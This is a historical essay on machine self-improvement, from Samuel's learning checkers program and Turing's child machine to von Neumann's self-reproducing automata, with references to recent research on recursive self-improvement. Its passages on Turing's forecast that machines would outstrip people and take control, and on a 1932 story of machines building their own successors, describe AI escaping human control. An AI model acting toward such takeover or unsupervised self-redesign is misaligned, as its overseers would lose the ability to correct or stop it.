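# Machine self-improvement from Turing to Good: from learning by experience to machines that design machines

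## Two meanings of machine self-improvement

Machine self-improvement is any process by which a machine's own activity makes it, or its successor, better at its tasks. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Between 1948 and the mid-1960s, the mathematicians Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky and the proposers of a summer workshop at Dartmouth College wrote about machines that would become more capable partly through their own operation, and some of them predicted when this would happen.

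Early writers on machine self-improvement did not all mean the same thing by it. A program that plays better checkers after many games has improved itself in the ordinary sense, and so has a program that writes a better program. But the checkers player only practices within a design that people gave it, while the program-writer does the work of a designer. The confusion persists in recent research. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found a vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve") that fails to separate quite different ambitions. "Recursive self-improvement", the current name for machines designing better machines when each improvement helps to produce the next, is also used loosely. A 2026 workshop on the subject at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, invited work on changes to anything from a system's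 memory to its architecture.

### The learning version and the design version

In the learning version, the machine improves through experience or teaching, while people design the machine and its way of learning. For example, each time a user marks a message as junk, a spam filter adjusts the weight it gives to certain words and senders, and so it catches more junk later. Its engineers decided beforehand what it would count and how a correction would change the weights.

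The classic early case is a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to play a better game than the person who wrote its program. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of measurable features, called terms. During play, it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and used the difference to correct the weights. It also chose which terms to use, 16 at a time, from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied. When a term repeatedly came out as the least useful, the program moved it to the end of the list of terms waiting to be used. Samuel conceded that one might argue the program should generate its own terms, but he knew of no satisfactory scheme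 for that.

In the design version, a machine designs a better machine, which may be a changed copy of itself or a separate successor. If a programmer asks an AI coding assistant to rewrite the software that the assistant runs on, and the new release works better, the assistant has done the work of an engineer. Compilers are an older and more modest example. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions that a processor can execute. Many compilers also speed up the code they translate, so a compiler that processes its own source code can produce a faster compiler.

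"Self" is a loose word here. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerns a feedback process in technological development, which may involve many AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computing centers without any single program rewriting its own code. Even if a program did rewrite itself, most of its original code might disappear over many generations. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that such a system is trying to create a different system that pursues the same goals better.

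Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make much the same distinction with a biological analogy in *From AGI to ASI*. They call improvement "genetic" when it works through code and blueprints for the next system, and "memetic" when it works through data and accumulated experience, as culture does among people. AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by training on its own games, with a fixed "genetic" setup. They add that people owe most of their recent gains to culture because human genes change so slowly. An AI system has quick and fine-grained access to its own blueprint, so the balance could be different for machines.

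### Why a new program is almost a new machine

Nobody could make a mechanical adding machine play chess without rebuilding it. If every machine were like this, a machine that designs better machines would need a workshop. In 1936, Turing removed most of this difficulty in theory. Each of the imaginary machines he described followed a finite "table of behaviour", which specified what it would do next in every situation it could meet. The entry *Alan Turing* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a table is what we would now call a program. A universal machine's own table enables it to read the table of any other computing machine and do whatever that machine would have done. Turing's friend David Champernowne, an economist, thought a universal machine was impractical because it would need a space as big as the Albert Hall.

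Electronics made it practical. Von Neumann in 1945 and Turing in 1946 each described a design for a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. A program on such a computer can write or alter instructions as readily as numbers. Since a universal machine with a new program behaves as a new machine, a program that writes a better program has, for most purposes, built a better machine. Turing remarked in 1946 that programming need never become drudgery, because any processes that are quite mechanical "may be turned over to the machine itself". Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) quoted the entrepreneur Richard Socher making the same point, that "AI is code, and AI can code."

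The equivalence has limits. A universal machine can imitate a faster machine, but not at the same speed, and no program can add memory that the computer lacks. Better chips still have to be made in a factory, and Genewein and colleagues expect such physical steps to dampen any rapid cycle of improvement.

To tell the two kinds of self-improvement apart, it is better to ask what the altered part of a program does than whether the program has changed its own code. The second question has no clear answer in a stored-program computer, which keeps instructions and data in the same memory. Samuel's program stored its weights in the same memory as its instructions, and it altered the formula it used to choose moves, which could, at a stretch, be called reprogramming.

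### Four questions to ask of each case

To distinguish kinds of machine self-improvement, we can ask what the process changes (stored data, the program, the method of learning or the hardware), who or what makes the change, who judges whether the result is better, and whether the gain makes the next change easier. Surveys of current work rely on similar questions. Two of them appear in the title of *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

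On what changes, the clearest account comes from robotics. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, split a system into a learner and an improver. For a robot that picks up objects, the learner includes its policy for grasping. The improver is whatever turns experience into a better policy: the choice of what to practice, the scoring of attempts, the procedure for updating. Write x for the learner, φ for the improver and D for the experience from one round t. Then, in slightly simplified notation,

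xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ; φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

The rule U uses the current improver, φ, to produce the next learner, x, and the rule R produces the next improver. In plain learning, φ never changes and only x improves. If the robot finds too few slipping objects in its training data, changes how it collects data and keeps that change for later training, then φ has changed too. A similar distinction applies to hardware. Yampolskiy does not count buying more memory as recursive improvement, but he would count engineering a faster type of memory.

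Samuel's experiments show how easily a program can be credited with a change that a person made. The program adjusted its own weights, but Samuel changed the method by which it learned. In a first series of 28 games, the learning program played a second version of itself that kept its scoring formula until the learner had beaten it. The learner won 16 games and lost 12, and its weights swung erratically. Samuel then revised the learning procedure, in part by making the program bring in new terms every 32 moves instead of every eight. In the first 28 games of the next series, the learner won 18, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned that the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, but he judged the new procedure much more stable.

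Today people and machines often do the work together, and definitions differ on how much of it the machine must do. Cunningham (2026) collected sixty years of these definitions in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In one of them, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic distinguishes a "maximalist" version, where a system autonomously designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, where the productivity of the AI laboratories begins to compound. Yampolskiy is stricter. He calls improvement by a mixed team of scientists and software "indirect" recursive improvement, and he doubts that "self-improvement" is the right word while the scientists themselves remain unenhanced.

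Improvement also depends on a measure, which somebody has to choose. Samuel told his program that it was good to have more pieces than the opponent. He noted that if he had reversed the sign of that one term, the program would have played "give-away" checkers and, with learning, become better at it. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to a measure and distinguish three ways of checking the result. A person may review every change, an automatic signal such as a test suite may check the changes while people audit the outcomes, or the system may approve its own changes with no human review. Most of the papers they surveyed use the second arrangement. Their main distinction is between improvement against a fixed outside measure, which they expect to converge, and improvement in which the system also revises the measure.

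Runaway progress depends on each gain making the next one easier, which is the hardest of these things to establish. Samuel expected his program's game to become harder and harder to improve as it learned. Design work doesn't guarantee acceleration either. In Yampolskiy's illustration, a compiler that optimizes its own code might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. It runs out of improvements because a faster compiler finds the same savings as a slow one, only sooner. For progress to build on itself, the machine must also become better at finding improvements. Cunningham's definitions include the philosopher David Chalmers' 2010 "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Predictions of acceleration depend on something like this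 thesis, and it could fail. Liu and colleagues stress that a system may keep producing better agents while its way of producing them stays the same.

In principle, an experiment can test this. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) trains a common learner L₀ separately with the old procedure P and the new procedure P′, using the same resources and final evaluation J. The new procedure is an improvement only if J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)), or, in the paper's plain wording, if it teaches better. A robot that grasps better than it did last month has not passed this test, because its old procedure might have produced the same gain.

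### Cases in between

Many systems fall between the two versions, such as a program that tunes its own learning rule. Samuel wrote the formula that turned his program's errors into corrections of its weights. In a learned optimizer, a present-day technique, a training process finds such a formula. The machine has then produced part of its own method of learning, which sounds like design, but people wrote the training process. Good called improving the method of improvement "type II learning" as early as 1959.

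Other cases look similar but differ in what they carry forward. Han and colleagues compare several kinds of meta-learning, or learning to learn. One well-known method, MAML, learns a good starting point from which a fixed rule adapts to each new task, so the rule never improves. A system that writes new code for scoring a robot's attempts, and trains the next policy with that code, does change part of the improver, even if the program that generates the code stays the same. A more modest case is a chatbot that criticizes and rewrites its own answer, which improves only the answer if nothing is kept after the conversation.

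In architecture search, a program tries many layouts for a neural network and keeps those that score best. Genewein and colleagues list it among the weak, non-autonomous forms of recursive improvement already in use. The program picks the design, but people usually set the range of possible designs and the way they are scored. Samuel's checkers program worked in much the same way with his list of 38 terms, but it chose features of a checkers position, while architecture search chooses the structure of a learner.

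These cases form a range, so the two versions can seem to differ only in degree. Each step lets the machine change something that people had previously fixed, but some further rule always stays fixed. In the equations above, even a system that revises its improver follows a rule R that somebody had to supply.

The two ends of the range have different limits. With its look-ahead and list of terms fixed, Samuel's program could play no better than the best weighting of those terms allowed, however many games it played. To improve it further, Samuel had to think of new terms. A machine at the far end would think of the terms itself, revise its learning procedure and, if necessary, design the computer to run it all. Such a machine is limited by its skill as a designer, but its successor may be a better designer. The learning version lacks that possibility, which is why the design version attracted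 the more dramatic predictions.

Later writers have often merged the two meanings. Yampolskiy quotes Turing's proposal for a "child machine", a simple program meant to reach adult ability through education, and says that Good, Minsky and von Neumann echoed the same approach. But the passage he gives from Good is about machines that design better machines. A checkers program can confirm a prediction that machines will improve with practice without testing a prediction that they will design their successors, so anyone checking an old forecast has to determine which the forecaster meant before looking at the date.

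## Turing's child machine, 1948 to 1951

Before he had a computer to try it on, Turing was planning a machine that could learn. In a public lecture in February 1947 he said that "what we want is a machine that can learn from experience", and that letting a machine alter its own instructions would provide the mechanism. That autumn he took a year's leave from the National Physical Laboratory, a British government research center, to pursue the idea. In the summer of 1948 he handed in a report called "Intelligent Machinery". The laboratory's director, Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, dismissed it as a "schoolboy's essay". Turing never published the report, and it came out only in 1968, so most early readers knew his views on learning machines from a 1950 article. The best text of the report is in *The Essential Turing* (Turing, 2004), edited by Jack Copeland.

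### Paper and screwdriver interference

In the report, Turing distinguished two ways people can interfere with a machine from outside. In "screwdriver interference", someone removes parts of the machine and puts in others. In "paper interference", someone only gives the machine information, which changes its behavior. The two differ greatly for an adding machine, but Turing concluded that paper interference could be as useful as screwdriver interference for a universal machine, because a new program makes it behave as a new machine. He regarded people as machines that undergo a great deal of paper interference. He wrote that it would be unfair to expect a machine straight from the factory to compete with a university graduate, who has had twenty years of it.

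If a program can be changed from outside by paper, it seems that a machine could also change its own program. Turing thought that speaking of a machine changing itself was "really a nonsensical form of phraseology", though convenient. As he defined it, a machine is completely described by a rule that gives the next configuration for every configuration. The rule already covers the configurations in which the instructions in memory have changed, so a program that rewrites one of its own lines is still following the rule. Similarly, a chess player who always switches to a new opening after a loss is following the same policy each time.

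Turing nevertheless kept a restricted sense in which a machine could be said to modify itself. He suggested dividing a machine's operations into normal and self-modifying ones, and regarding the machine as unaltered as long as it performs only normal ones. The idea is of little interest unless we make the division carefully. He had in mind the ACE, the stored-program computer he had designed for the laboratory, in which programs would fill large parts of the memory. When the computer's own operations changed the contents of those parts, one would naturally speak of the machine modifying itself.

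In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the article that made his ideas on machine intelligence widely known, Turing returned to the puzzle of how a machine's rules can change if they already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change during learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. This applies to both versions of self-improvement, since some rule always stays fixed, and whether we call a change "self-modification" depends on where we draw the line between that rule and the ones that change.

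### Training by pleasure and pain

Turing's 1948 report proposed starting with an "unorganized machine", wired largely at random, and shaping it by training. In his simplest kind, each unit receives signals from two others chosen at random, and outputs 0 if both signals are 1, and 1 otherwise. In a second kind, each connection also had a small circuit that could either pass signals on with 0 and 1 swapped or block them, so that a trainer could enable some pathways and disable others. Turing believed that such a network, given enough units, could be set up to do any required job, though he offered no proof. He suspected that the cortex of a human infant was also an unorganized machine. According to Copeland, Turing was, as far as anyone knows, the first to consider building computers from trainable networks of randomly arranged, neuron-like parts.

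Turing found that training such networks by hand took too much work, so he experimented with a third design, the P-type machine, which resembles a rule book with some rules missing and is not a network. At every moment the machine is in one of N numbered situations. In situation s it performs a set action and then moves to one of two next situations. Alternative 0 is the remainder when 2s is divided by N, and alternative 1 is the remainder when 2s + 1 is divided by N. In some situations a memory unit or a signal from the teacher determines which alternative the machine takes, and in the rest training determines it.

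The machine keeps a table of the choices that training can affect. Each entry is uncertain, tentative or definite. When the machine meets an uncertain entry, it picks 0 or 1 at random and records the choice as tentative. It then makes the same choice whenever it returns to that situation. A pain signal turns every tentative entry back to uncertain, including the good choices, and a pleasure signal makes every tentative entry definite.

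Turing illustrated the design with a machine that has five situations. The last two columns of the table below follow from his rule, where a remainder of 0 means situation 5.

| Situation | Visible action | What determines the next step | Next situation if 0 | Next situation if 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | training | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B | training | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | training | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A | teacher's signal | 3 | 4 |
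| 5 | C | memory unit | 5 | 1 |

In Turing's sample run, the machine starts in situation 3 with every entry uncertain. Its next situation is the remainder when either six (twice three) or seven (one more) is divided by five, so it can go to situation 1 or situation 2. It draws a random 0, records it as tentative and goes to situation 1. There it draws a 1, which sends it back to situation 3. These steps match Turing's if the first draw uses the second digit in his printed list of random digits. Both entries are now tentative, so the machine alternates between the two situations, and an observer sees it perform B, A, B, A, B, A.

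On the seventh step, the teacher applies pain, and both entries become uncertain again. The machine moves to situation 1 once more, but this time it has to draw again. It gets a 0 and goes to situation 2, where another 0 takes it to situation 4. There, the next move depends on the teacher's signal. A 1 keeps the machine in situation 4 for two more steps, and a 0 then sends it to situation 3. Since the pain also erased the old entry for situation 3, the machine draws again, gets a 1 and goes to situation 2 instead of situation 1. The teacher has broken the cycle, but the pain only made the machine try something else, without indicating what it should do.

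Turing wanted to train a P-type machine, which starts with a largely blank rule book, into a universal machine. Its scattered memory units made this difficult, so he added an orderly external memory, with a ring of 64 squares and a main store of 2³² binary digits. The machine existed only on paper, and Turing carried out its rules by hand. He reported that he had succeeded. Each instruction named four places in the main store. The machine took the digits p and q from the first two places, put 1 − pq in the third, and looked for its next instruction at the fourth. This one operation, repeated often enough, is sufficient for any computation.

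But he found the technique "perhaps a little disappointing". He first ran the machine for a long time under continuous pain while varying some of the signals that reached it. Constant pain cancels every tentative entry, so the machine kept choosing at random, and its actions gradually showed how its situations were connected. After observing it for some thousands of moments, Turing could tell which situation it was in at any time. He then worked out which entries would turn it into a universal machine. Finally, he let it wander through its situations, rewarding each right choice and punishing each wrong or irrelevant one until the table matched his plan.

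As Turing remarked, nobody teaches a child this way. He had reverse-engineered the machine and designed the finished program himself, then used pleasure and pain signals to enter it very slowly. The experiment showed that these two signals were enough to install a program of any complexity, but it gave little reason to think that a machine would work out anything its teacher had not.

Turing had hoped that a machine taught to add, and later to multiply by repeated addition, might reuse the old routine within the new one. He could picture in some detail how this would happen, but he could not do experiments on a large enough scale to see it. He expected electronic computers to make such experiments feasible. If someone programmed "teaching policies" into the computers, they could also run the teaching, and Turing would break in from time to time as a kind of "inspector of schools".

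Half a century later, engineers could do what Turing had asked for, and in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* Rouly describes building P-type machines in software and on a programmable chip. In one experiment, simulated mice had to find food by smell in an enclosure. None of the 255 mice without a P-type controller survived. Most of the 255 mice with one also failed, but three adapted so well that Rouly had to end their runs for lack of time. They had learned to stay near the food instead of exploring. This is learning of a very limited kind. Rouly judges the P-type machine to be little more than a "hill-climber", which takes whatever step improves its position, though it can go on adapting for as long as it runs.

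### The child program and its education

The 1950 article replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test Turing called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both out of sight, and has to tell which is which. Turing thought the engineering would probably be adequate and the main difficulty would be writing the program.

Turing's argument for the child machine begins with an estimate of how long a program that could play the imitation game would be. He put the capacity of the human brain at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, preferred the lower figures, and thought that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking. He would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits, which he reckoned was about half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That was roughly 6,000 times the storage of the computer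 at Manchester, where he then worked, which held about 165,000 digits. He considered 10⁷ digits practicable even with the techniques of 1950.

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He calculated that sixty people working at that rate might finish the program in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", and concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable". His estimate holds if they work every day of the year, which would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50). With 250 working days a year, they would produce only 750 million.

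Turing thought it would be quicker to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it than to write one for an adult's mind. He said an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that we would not call education. He hoped that the initial state was simple, and that a child's brain might be like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". As a first approximation, educating the machine would take about as much work as bringing up a human child. The proposal therefore moves most of the labor from programmers to teachers. Its weak point is the assumption that an infant's brain contains so little mechanism, which Turing calls a hope and does not support with evidence.

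Turing also allowed for a more complex child machine, with a complete system of logical inference built in. Much of its memory would then hold definitions and propositions. Some of the propositions would be commands. If the machine had accepted that everything its teacher says is true, and the teacher told it to do its homework, it could infer the command and start work. Other propositions would guide its reasoning, such as a rule against using a method when another had proved quicker. Turing expected that the machine could find some of these rules itself by generalizing from experience. It would then improve its reasoning as well as add to its knowledge, although people would still have supplied the system of inference.

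Teaching only by reward and punishment would be very slow. Turing pointed out that if a teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child learning to recite "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to memorize, by guessing at the text and receiving a blow for every wrong guess. The child would end up "very sore indeed". A signal that can only be a reward or a punishment carries at most one binary digit, so at one signal a second, day and night, a teacher would need almost 32 years to convey 10⁹ digits.

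Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in some language. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in the language, and would then do most of the teaching through it. The P-type machine already had channels of this kind, such as the signal that held it in situation 4. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) compares Turing's scheme of rewards with Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning in which a program learns to prefer actions that have led to reward. It adds that researchers in child development have since put more weight on curiosity than on external rewards, which supports Turing's view that rewards could be only part of an education.

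Turing also expected that the teacher would "often be very largely ignorant" of what was happening inside the pupil. In an ordinary calculation, by contrast, the programmer tries to know the state of the machine at every step. *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes a developmental approach to building AI, relates the remark to modern neural networks, which people train from outside with only a partial understanding of what forms within them.

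### A cycle of redesign with a person in it

Turing warned that nobody should expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it was better or worse. He compared this process to evolution, in which the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected it to go faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages and because the experimenter need not wait for random mutations. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it".

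By 1950 Turing had described a repeated cycle in which a human experimenter tests each design for a learning machine and replaces it with a better one. The child machine improves itself by learning from its education, while the experimenter thinks of each change to its design and decides whether to keep it. For self-improvement to extend to design, a machine would have to do the experimenter's job. The experimenter does not become more intelligent from one cycle to the next, so Turing had no reason to expect growing intelligence to speed up the cycles.

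Elsewhere in the article, Turing gave machines some of this work. One objection to machine intelligence was that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. Turing replied that it could, and that it might be used "to help in making up its own programmes" or to predict the effects of changing its structure. It could also observe the results of its behavior and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

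This is the closest the 1950 article comes to the design version. Engineers predict the effect of an alteration before approving a new design, and a machine that helps to write its own programs is doing design work. But Turing claims only that the machine helps, and he takes its purpose as given. He does not suggest that the altered machine would be better at making further alterations, or that it would build a successor. A compiler that speeds up its own code would fit most of his description, as would a program that corrects its weights after each game.

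The 1948 report contains a bolder idea, that a machine could write programs by searching for proofs. Turing wrote that a universal machine has perfect discipline but would obey "the most ridiculous orders". He said it lacked initiative, and he thought that problems requiring initiative usually amounted to a search for a number with some property. Finding a program for a given task is one such problem, because every program can be matched with a number. Trying the numbers in order would be futile, since the right one would normally lie between 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But a computer with a built-in system of logic could search for a proof instead, and a proof of the right form would yield the program.

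Under this plan, a machine does the programmer's work and a person only specifies the task, including how accurate and how fast the program must be. One task could have been to find a better method of search. The machine would then have improved its own ability to write programs, completing the design version of self-improvement. Turing did not take this step in 1948, and he did not mention the idea when he described the experimenter's cycle in 1950.

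Readers who look for runaway improvement in Turing usually find it in his comparison of minds with atomic piles (nuclear reactors). A neutron that enters a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to them prompts, on average, less than one idea in reply. A few are "supercritical", and in them one idea may lead to a whole theory of secondary and more remote ideas. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

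If each idea prompts k further ideas on average, one idea leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … ideas, including the first. When k is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k), which is two ideas for k = 0.5 and ten for k = 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. A small difference in k between two minds can therefore make an enormous difference to how many ideas they produce when k is near 1.

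In Turing's comparison of the mind to an atomic pile, ideas multiply as neutrons do, but the mind that has them stays the same. The pile likewise stays the same size, and its multiplication factor, k, never rises. An explosion of ability would require a pile that makes itself bigger. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, later borrowed the phrase "critical size" for a claim much closer to that. Turing offered the comparison as an answer to the complaint that machines do only what we tell them. He did not consider it a strong answer, and classed it among "recitations tending to produce belief".

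### The schoolmaster and the mechanic

In about 1951 Turing gave a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio program made in Manchester. He returned to the education of machines and said it would be easy to arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically built it into a form that somebody had intended from the start. He called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. His own training of the P-type machine in 1948 fits this description rather well. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) takes the passage to mean that a preprogrammed machine is irrelevant to Turing's test, which would explain why he thought research on learning machines was the way to pass it.

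To rule out such cheating, Turing divided the work between two people. A competent schoolmaster would teach the machine without being allowed detailed knowledge of its inner workings. The mechanic who built it could keep it in running order but could take no part in the teaching. If he suspected a fault, he could return the machine to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. These rules would prevent anyone from studying the machine's wiring and then drilling a finished program into it. Turing added that he wouldn't adopt them at the experimental stage, since they would only test the mechanic's good faith. At that stage one person could redesign the machine after seeing how it learned, as in the cycle of 1950.

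Turing also sketched how the machine might work. It would keep a chronological memory of everything said to it or by it and of every move in its games, along with several "indexes of experiences". In Go, for example, one index would list patterns of stones on parts of the board. When the machine had to move, it would look up the present pattern and choose based on what it did on earlier occasions and whether the outcome was good or bad. If the indications conflicted, it would need a rule for weighing them. At first a crude rule would do, such as taking the option with the most indications in its favor.

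Late in its education, however, the machine would probably have investigated "the whole question of procedure" for itself, again with the help of an index, and might have arrived at a highly sophisticated rule. It would then be revising how it turns experience into decisions, eight years before Good named type II learning. It might also introduce new kinds of index after noticing special features of the old ones. Turing described the result he hoped for without explaining how the machine would reach it, and in 1959 Samuel still had no satisfactory way to make his checkers program invent its own terms.

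The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would come to treat other things as good or bad because they had so often accompanied pleasure or pain. Certain expressions of anger might become so ominous that the schoolmaster no longer had to "apply the cane". Turing also wanted the machine to have a random element, a tape of 0s and 1s that it would consult when making choices. An experimenter could then fake ten of those choices to steer the machine's development. About one machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would get the same ten digits by chance and develop as far without help.

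Turing ended the talk by considering what would follow if such machines were possible. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because the machines would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Turing's prediction that machines would overtake us is as dramatic as anything Good wrote later, but it doesn't depend on machines designing other machines. He expected them to overtake us because they never lose what they've learned and because they learn from one another. He had already argued in 1948 that an isolated person develops no intellectual power, and that the human community carries out the search for new techniques, which he called the "cultural search". Genewein and colleagues would describe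 this kind of improvement as memetic. Turing does not show that it would be fast. People also learn from one another, and their culture took thousands of years to accumulate, so the speed he expected must come from something else, perhaps from electronic parts, which he estimated in 1950 to be about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells.

### What Turing forecast, and by when

Turing made several predictions between 1950 and 1952, and they differ in what they predict as well as in their dates.

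| Source | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, article, October 1950 | An average interrogator will have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes | "in about fifty years' time" |
| Turing, same article | People can speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them | "at the end of the century" |
| Turing, same article | A machine helps to make up its own programs | the "near future" |
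| Turing, same article | Machines compete with people in all purely intellectual fields (a hope) | "eventually" |
| Turing, talk on *The '51 Society*, about 1951 | Machines outstrip human powers | not long after machine thinking has started |
| Turing, BBC talk, May 1951 | It is extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's | "at the end of the century" |
| Turing, same talk | Machines surpass us, if they ever do | almost certainly "within the next millennium" |
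| Turing, BBC discussion, January 1952 | A machine stands a chance in the imitation game with no questions barred | "at least 100 years" |

Turing's most precise forecast was that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, so the machine would have to fool the interrogator at least 30 percent of the time. Copeland notes that some commentators have misreported this as a claim that computers would deceive the interrogator 70 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so Turing was predicting that an average person would do at best somewhat better than chance. The computer was to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes.

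Turing's forecast that it would be *possible* to program computers to play the imitation game this well does not depend on the method. He suggested the child machine as a way to get there sooner than sixty programmers could. A machine that passed with a program written entirely by hand would confirm the forecast without testing the child-machine proposal.

In a radio discussion in January 1952, Turing gave a longer forecast than his earlier fifty years, but for a harder test. A jury would question a series of contestants, some of them machines, and a machine would have to fool a considerable proportion of the jury. His colleague Max Newman, the Manchester mathematician, supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say", Turing answered. Copeland reads the two forecasts as compatible, since the first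 concerns a short interview and a modest rate of error and the second a more substantial success.

In a talk in May 1951, Turing called it "probable" that by the end of the century a machine could answer typed questions so well that it would be extremely difficult to guess whether a person was answering. He gave no time limit for the interview and no rate of success, so this forecast is harder to check than his 1950 one. He thought that imitating a brain would probably require a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, or an equivalent advance in storing information.

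In the same talk he considered what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. He said that even if we kept them subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this danger with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which nobody expects for several million years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. This forecast does not contradict his remark about our feeble powers, because it sets only a latest date, and the remark concerns how quickly machines would overtake us once they had begun to think, which he never dated.

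## Machines that build or select better machines: von Neumann, McCulloch and Ashby

Turing ended his talk on *The '51 Society* with a reference to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's 2020 history of self-replicating machines, traces the novel's theme to a letter on machine evolution that Butler sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. By 1872, Butler thought that other machines helped produce nearly every machine, and that people were putting incalculable labor into "making machines breed better and better". People still make the improvements in Butler's account, but machines make them in *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), a story from the magazine *Amazing Stories*. Facing an invasion from space, the machines build a new thinking machine, F-1, and give it all the science that people and machines have accumulated. F-1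 takes a hint from a human scientist, builds the smaller and more powerful F-2, and burns out. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing, because "my type is better", and goes on to build further machines.

### A constructor, a copier and a controller

Von Neumann took up machine reproduction as a problem in logic. He used "automaton" to mean any system, living or artificial, that processes information or builds things by definite rules. *The New Machine* points out that his self-reproducing automaton and Turing's report on learning machines both date from 1948. Von Neumann outlined the automaton that September in a lecture, *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He worked it out more fully in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which were published only in 1966, in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

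Von Neumann began with two beliefs that each seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that when machines build machines, each generation should be simpler than the one before. A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes, and an automaton that builds another must apparently contain both a complete description of it and the equipment to carry the description out. The second is that living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and that their descendants have evolved to be more complicated.

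To see whether a machine could do the same, von Neumann imagined an automaton floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of loose parts. He needed about a dozen kinds, such as switches, rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and organs that weld or cut. The parts have to be simpler than whole organisms, to avoid assuming what was to be explained, but larger than atoms, to avoid too much physical detail. He left out the supply of energy.

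The automaton works from a coded description, a chain of girders that serves as a punched tape, with a side piece for 1 and a gap for 0. The chain is easy to copy because it runs in only one direction. Von Neumann could have had the automaton inspect a finished machine and copy it directly, but a machine's parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones have already been copied.

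φ(X) is the description of a machine X. The constructor, A, takes in φ(X) and builds X out of loose parts, using up the description as it goes. The copier, B, takes in any description and makes two copies of it. The controller, C, first switches on B to copy φ(X), then switches on A to build X from one of the copies, and finally attaches the other copy to X and releases the pair.

So far, the automaton can build anything it has a description of. Von Neumann's key step was to give it a description of itself, A + B + C.

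| Stage | Machines (A + B + C) | Descriptions φ(A + B + C) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| B has copied the description | 1 | 2 |
| A has built a machine from one copy | 2 | 1 |
| C has cut the new machine loose | 1 parent, 1 offspring | 1, attached to the offspring |

The parent ends up without a description and cannot repeat the process. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, noted that if B made three copies instead of two, both machines would be complete.

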